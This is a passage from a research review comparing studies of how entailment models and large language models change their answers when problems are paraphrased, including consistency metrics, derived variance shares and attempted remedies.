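After PaRTE, several groups tested entailment models and large language models with reworded problems of their own. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, had people write the paraphrases. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, gave each model five chances to slip on every problem. Zgreabăn and colleagues replaced words in both sentences at once, and Faghih and colleagues moved from entailment to factual questions and mathematics. Their rates cannot be compared directly, because each group counted something different as a failure:

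| Test | What changes | What counts as a failure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaRTE | The premise, the hypothesis or both | The answer changes | 8 to 17% of pairs |
| Srikanth and colleagues | One part of a reasoning problem | The model is right on one phrasing and wrong on another | 8 to 14% of pairs of phrasings (RoBERTa) |
| Arakelyan and colleagues | The hypothesis, five times | Any of the five rewrites changes a right answer | 12.9% of right answers on familiar data, 23.7% on other data |
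| Zgreabăn and colleagues | A word that both sentences share | Too few of a problem's variants are right | Models keep their original accuracy only if about half the variants must be right |
| Faghih and colleagues | The question | The most common result across paraphrases differs from the original result | 13.9% of questions (GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA) |

The number of rewordings alone makes a large difference to how many answers change. If each rewording had an independent 8% chance of changing an answer, 8% of answers would change after one rewording, and 34% would change at least once in five.

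### Paraphrases written by people

Srikanth and colleagues used two tasks related to textual entailment, each with two possible answers. In defeasible inference, a model reads a premise, a hypothesis and an update, and judges whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, the premise is that a woman throws a bowling ball, and the hypothesis is that she gets a strike. The update says that the ball falls in the gutter, which makes the hypothesis less likely. In abductive inference, the model reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the more plausible of two middles.

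The researchers took 250 problems from each of four datasets and paid crowd workers to rewrite the update or the two middles. As they typed, the workers saw a Jaccard score measuring overlap with the original, which encouraged them to use different words. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase, leaving 7,782, or about eight per problem. The rules were looser than PaRTE's and allowed "The man got a discount" to become "The man saved 10% with a coupon", which adds a detail but doesn't change the reasoning or the right answer.

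Srikanth and colleagues define paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model is right on both, or wrong on both, of two phrasings of one problem. If θ is the share of a problem's phrasings that the model gets right, two phrasings picked at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Consistency is the average over all problems:

consistency = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²]

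A model that answers four of five phrasings correctly scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 on that problem. A model that answers all five correctly, or all five incorrectly, scores 1.

RoBERTa scored between 0.86 and 0.92 for consistency on the four datasets, after an adjustment for how the researchers had selected the problems. On abductive inference, a bag-of-words model and a BiLSTM both scored a perfect 1, with an accuracy of 52%. They probably picked the same option every time, like the program that always answers "entailed". RoBERTa models trained on at most 5% of the defeasible inference training examples were also highly consistent, because they gave every problem the same answer. They became less consistent as they learned to tell problems apart.

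### PaRTE on the same scale

Consistency is hard to compare between models of different accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to disagree with itself. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also calculate how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from phrasing. For a model with accuracy A, the total variance of its correctness is A(1 − A). The part that arises within problems, from phrasing alone, is the average of θ(1 − θ), which equals (1 − consistency)/2. Dividing the second by the first gives

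share due to phrasing = (1 − consistency) / (2A(1 − A))

The share is 0 if phrasing never affects whether a model is right, and 1 if being right on one phrasing makes the model no more likely to be right on another.

The same formula works for PaRTE. With two labels, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so consistency is simply 1 minus the change rate. For A, the calculation below takes the average of a model's accuracy on the originals and on the paraphrases. RoBERTa's average is 0.832, so its share is 0.0799 / (2 × 0.832 × 0.168) = 0.29. Verma and colleagues did not calculate these shares, but their published percentages are enough to derive them:

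| Model | Change rate (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Share due to phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.50 | 72.3 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 7.99 | 83.2 | 0.29 |
| BoW | 15.27 | 54.3 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3 | 10.12 | 80.0 | 0.32 |
| BiLSTM | 16.69 | 51.4 | 0.33 |

When accuracy is taken into account, BERT ranks first instead of RoBERTa, and GPT-3 drops behind the bag-of-words model. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa could easily be due to chance. The small spread among the five models is more notable. BiLSTM looks twice as unstable as RoBERTa by change rate, but most of that difference disappears after the adjustment for accuracy. Relative to its accuracy, GPT-3 was about as sensitive to wording as the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

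RoBERTa's published scores on the human paraphrases give shares of 0.37 to 0.45, well above its 0.29 on PaRTE. The tasks also differ, so the paraphrases may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Human and machine paraphrases

For a fairer comparison, Srikanth and colleagues generated machine paraphrases of the same 1,000 problems with GPT-3 and a program built for paraphrasing. They checked the output by hand and kept 7,295 paraphrases. RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine paraphrases than on the human ones in three of the four datasets. The exception was a dataset about social norms whose problems have no premise, so the human writers may have had less context to work with.

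The people had changed more of the words and sentence structure. They had also seen the whole problem, while the programs were given only the sentence to rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that tests that use only machine-made paraphrases can be misleading, and cite PaRTE as an example of such a test.

PaRTE therefore probably understates how often models change their answers when people rephrase things. Its paraphrases came from a program trained on near-copies, so they may be even closer to the original wording than the machine-made ones in this comparison. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the comparison used only RoBERTa and the human paraphrases also strayed further from the original meaning. Some of the extra instability may come from added details like the coupon.

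The same study also provides evidence on whether words that give away the answer survive paraphrasing, which matters for PaRTE because nobody has published a hypothesis-only result on it. The researchers trained a RoBERTa model on the updates alone and selected the original problems it got right. Its accuracy fell from 100% on those problems to between 77% and 82% on their paraphrases. Some of that fall was inevitable because the researchers had kept only problems the model got right, but many of the clues seem to have disappeared with the original wording.

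A full RoBERTa model, which also saw the context, was inconsistent whether or not the original contained a likely clue. On SNLI problems, its consistency was 0.91 with a clue and 0.84 without, so the clues may have made it look more consistent. On the other two datasets, the difference was much smaller or reversed.

### Five rewrites of each hypothesis

Arakelyan and colleagues tested six transformers trained on MultiNLI, including RoBERTa-large. They used the language model FLAN-T5 to rewrite each hypothesis until there were five versions that the model under test classified as both entailing the original and entailed by it. Two human annotators reviewed 100 of the pairs and accepted 99% as equivalent.

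A model that fails this test gives contradictory answers. For example, it treats "Sweat built up upon his face" and "The sweat had built up on his face" as having the same meaning, but predicts that a premise about perspiration on a man's brow entails only one of them. The drawback is that only close paraphrases pass the check. Srikanth and colleagues call it extremely stringent, and the coupon sentence would fail it because a man can get a discount without a coupon.

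Arakelyan and colleagues used only the problems that a model had first answered correctly, and counted a failure if any of the five rewrites changed the model's label. The failure rate averaged 12.9% on MultiNLI and 23.7% on two datasets that the models had not trained on, SNLI and the deliberately difficult ANLI. On one part of ANLI, RoBERTa's original accuracy was only 27%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Many of its correct answers there must have been right by luck, and rewording easily changes such answers.

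On MultiNLI, RoBERTa failed at least one of five rewrites for 11.6% of the problems it had originally got right. On PaRTE, which tested one paraphrase at a time, it lost 5.5% of its right answers. The average failure rate for a single MultiNLI rewrite could be anywhere from 2.3%, if no two rewrites failed on the same problem, to 11.6%, if all five always failed together. PaRTE's figure lies within that range, so these results do not show which test RoBERTa handled better.

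The researchers also write that about half of the failures lead to the opposite label. This overstates the problem because neutral has no opposite, yet they counted every change away from neutral as a switch to the opposite label. Among entailed examples in MultiNLI, the models failed on 13.4% but switched to contradiction on only 2.8%. Most of the other failures were switches to neutral, a much smaller mistake.

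One of their measurements fits Verma and colleagues' suggestion that answers are unstable because models have little confidence in them. After a rewrite, the models were clearly less confident in predictions that had changed than in those that had not. A stronger test would check whether low confidence in the original answer predicts a change.

### New words, same reasoning

In MERGE, Zgreabăn and colleagues replaced the same word in both sentences of an entailment problem. If "A girl is riding a horse" entails "A girl is on a horse", the same should hold when "woman" replaces "girl" in both. The new sentences are not paraphrases, because their meaning has changed, but the reasoning is the same. The two sentences also have as many words in common as before, so a model can still use word overlap as a shortcut.

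Language models suggested replacement words, and the researchers kept only those that were at least as probable in the sentence as the originals. Each SNLI or MultiNLI problem in the test had at least 20 variants, and a model got credit for a problem only if it was right on a minimum share of its variants. When that minimum was about half, models matched their accuracy on the original problems. No model did so with a minimum above 58%, and from 60% upwards the models did significantly worse.

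The threshold is a poor measure of how inconsistent the models are. Suppose a model gets every variant right on 89 of 100 problems, none right on 9, and half right on the remaining 2. Its average accuracy is 90%. If its accuracy on the originals is also 90%, it can match that only while the minimum is no higher than half, even though its answers vary in correctness on only two problems. It is more informative that the models got 97% of the variants right when they had been right on the original problem, so they lost only about 3% of their right answers after a single replacement.

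Zgreabăn and colleagues also tested two small general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with six worked examples in the prompt. These models were up to 20 points less accurate on the original problems than the specialized entailment models, and their scores fell particularly steeply as the minimum rose.

### Factual questions and mathematics

Faghih and colleagues tested their 13 language models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and checked that each asked for the same information as the original. They used a paraphrase only if an entailment model trained on MultiNLI, the kind of model that PaRTE tests, also found that the paraphrase and the original entailed each other.

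For factual questions, the researchers classified each answer as right, wrong or declined, then compared the result on the original question with the most common result across all its phrasings. GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3% of the original SimpleQA questions and on 38.4% by majority, but the original and majority results differed on 13.9% of the questions. The published rates imply that about 4.3% of all questions changed from right to wrong or declined, and 4.4% changed in the opposite direction. As in PaRTE, the gains and losses canceled out. The remaining 5% or so changed between wrong and declined, which does not affect accuracy.

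A majority vote also hides occasional errors. GPT-4.1 answered every phrasing correctly for only 25.0% of the SimpleQA questions. On GSM8K, it solved 94.0% of the problems as originally worded but only 70.0% in every phrasing.

The GSM8K figure probably overstates the model's unreliability. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of a sample of GSM8K paraphrases. With about eight paraphrases per problem, nearly half of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase if such errors were independent. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1's original and majority results differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, so part of the apparent inconsistency had come from the paraphrases.

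Faghih and colleagues ran six versions of the Qwen 3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On average across the four datasets, larger versions were more consistent, and letting a model reason step by step before answering increased consistency further. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning made four of the six versions less consistent. For the largest version, the share of questions with a different majority result rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. This may be because reasoning helps a model work out a calculation but not recall an obscure fact.

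### Tests of newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and recorded the largest loss of accuracy from each kind of change. One of the researchers, Adina Williams, had earlier helped build MultiNLI. The models tested included two commercial ones from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by up to 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5. Typos and similar changes to individual words lowered it more, by up to 6.49 and 9.32 points respectively.

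Claude's accuracy fell only slightly, but more of its answers may have changed, since newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that rewriting by a language model may make questions easier by standardizing their language. That would be another reason to expect models to do worse on human paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues also calculated the share of variance that comes from wording, much as Srikanth and colleagues had, and it reached about half for some models. Their figure includes the effects of typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases, so it is not comparable with the shares for PaRTE.

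*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a more recent model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. With three rewordings of the instructions, the model kept its original label on 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of 1,000 tasks, so it changed 11 to 16% of its answers, a range similar to PaRTE's. But this test changed only the instructions, including the order of their sections, and kept the task descriptions the same.

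Effects are much larger in tests that loosen the requirement of equal meaning. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models on "cousin prompts", which make similar requests with subtle differences, and found that performance dropped by up to 61.8%. Since the requests differ, a model may fail the new one because it is harder.

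None of these three studies tests entailment, and no published work seems to have run PaRTE or a similar set on 2026 frontier models. Researchers in this area do still use entailment models to filter paraphrases. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used one to check reworded medical questions before testing 16 open models, and found that medical training did not reliably make a model more stable. They name PaRTE as a forerunner but write that it lacks a meaning check. This is wrong, since crowd workers rated its paraphrases for meaning and Van Durme's team checked the labels by hand. An entailment model costs less than human raters, but it may reject a good paraphrase or accept a bad one because of the sensitivity to wording that these tests measure.

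### Attempts at a remedy

Faghih and colleagues tried having models write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. On a subset of SimpleQA, this increased the number of right answers for six of seven models, which the researchers count as an improvement. But the same six models also gave more wrong answers, because they declined to answer less often:

| Model | Right, before and after (%) | Wrong, before and after (%) | Declined, before and after (%) |
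|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

The tradeoff looks worthwhile for GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 gave three more right answers per hundred questions but also 29 more wrong ones, which would not be worthwhile for most users. These results cover only the answers to the original questions, so they do not show whether the models became more consistent.

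Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. Choi measured consistency by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three phrasings of each question. On general-knowledge questions, the average standard deviation for Llama 3.1 8B fell by roughly a quarter, from about 0.22 to 0.16. It fell by about 12% for Mistral 7B and 5% for Qwen 3 4B.

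Llama's larger gain may be partly an artifact. Choi built the test from questions on which that same Llama model was inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would have tended to make it look more consistent. The results on mathematics were also mixed. Llama became more consistent but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, Mistral became more accurate but less consistent, and only Qwen improved on both.
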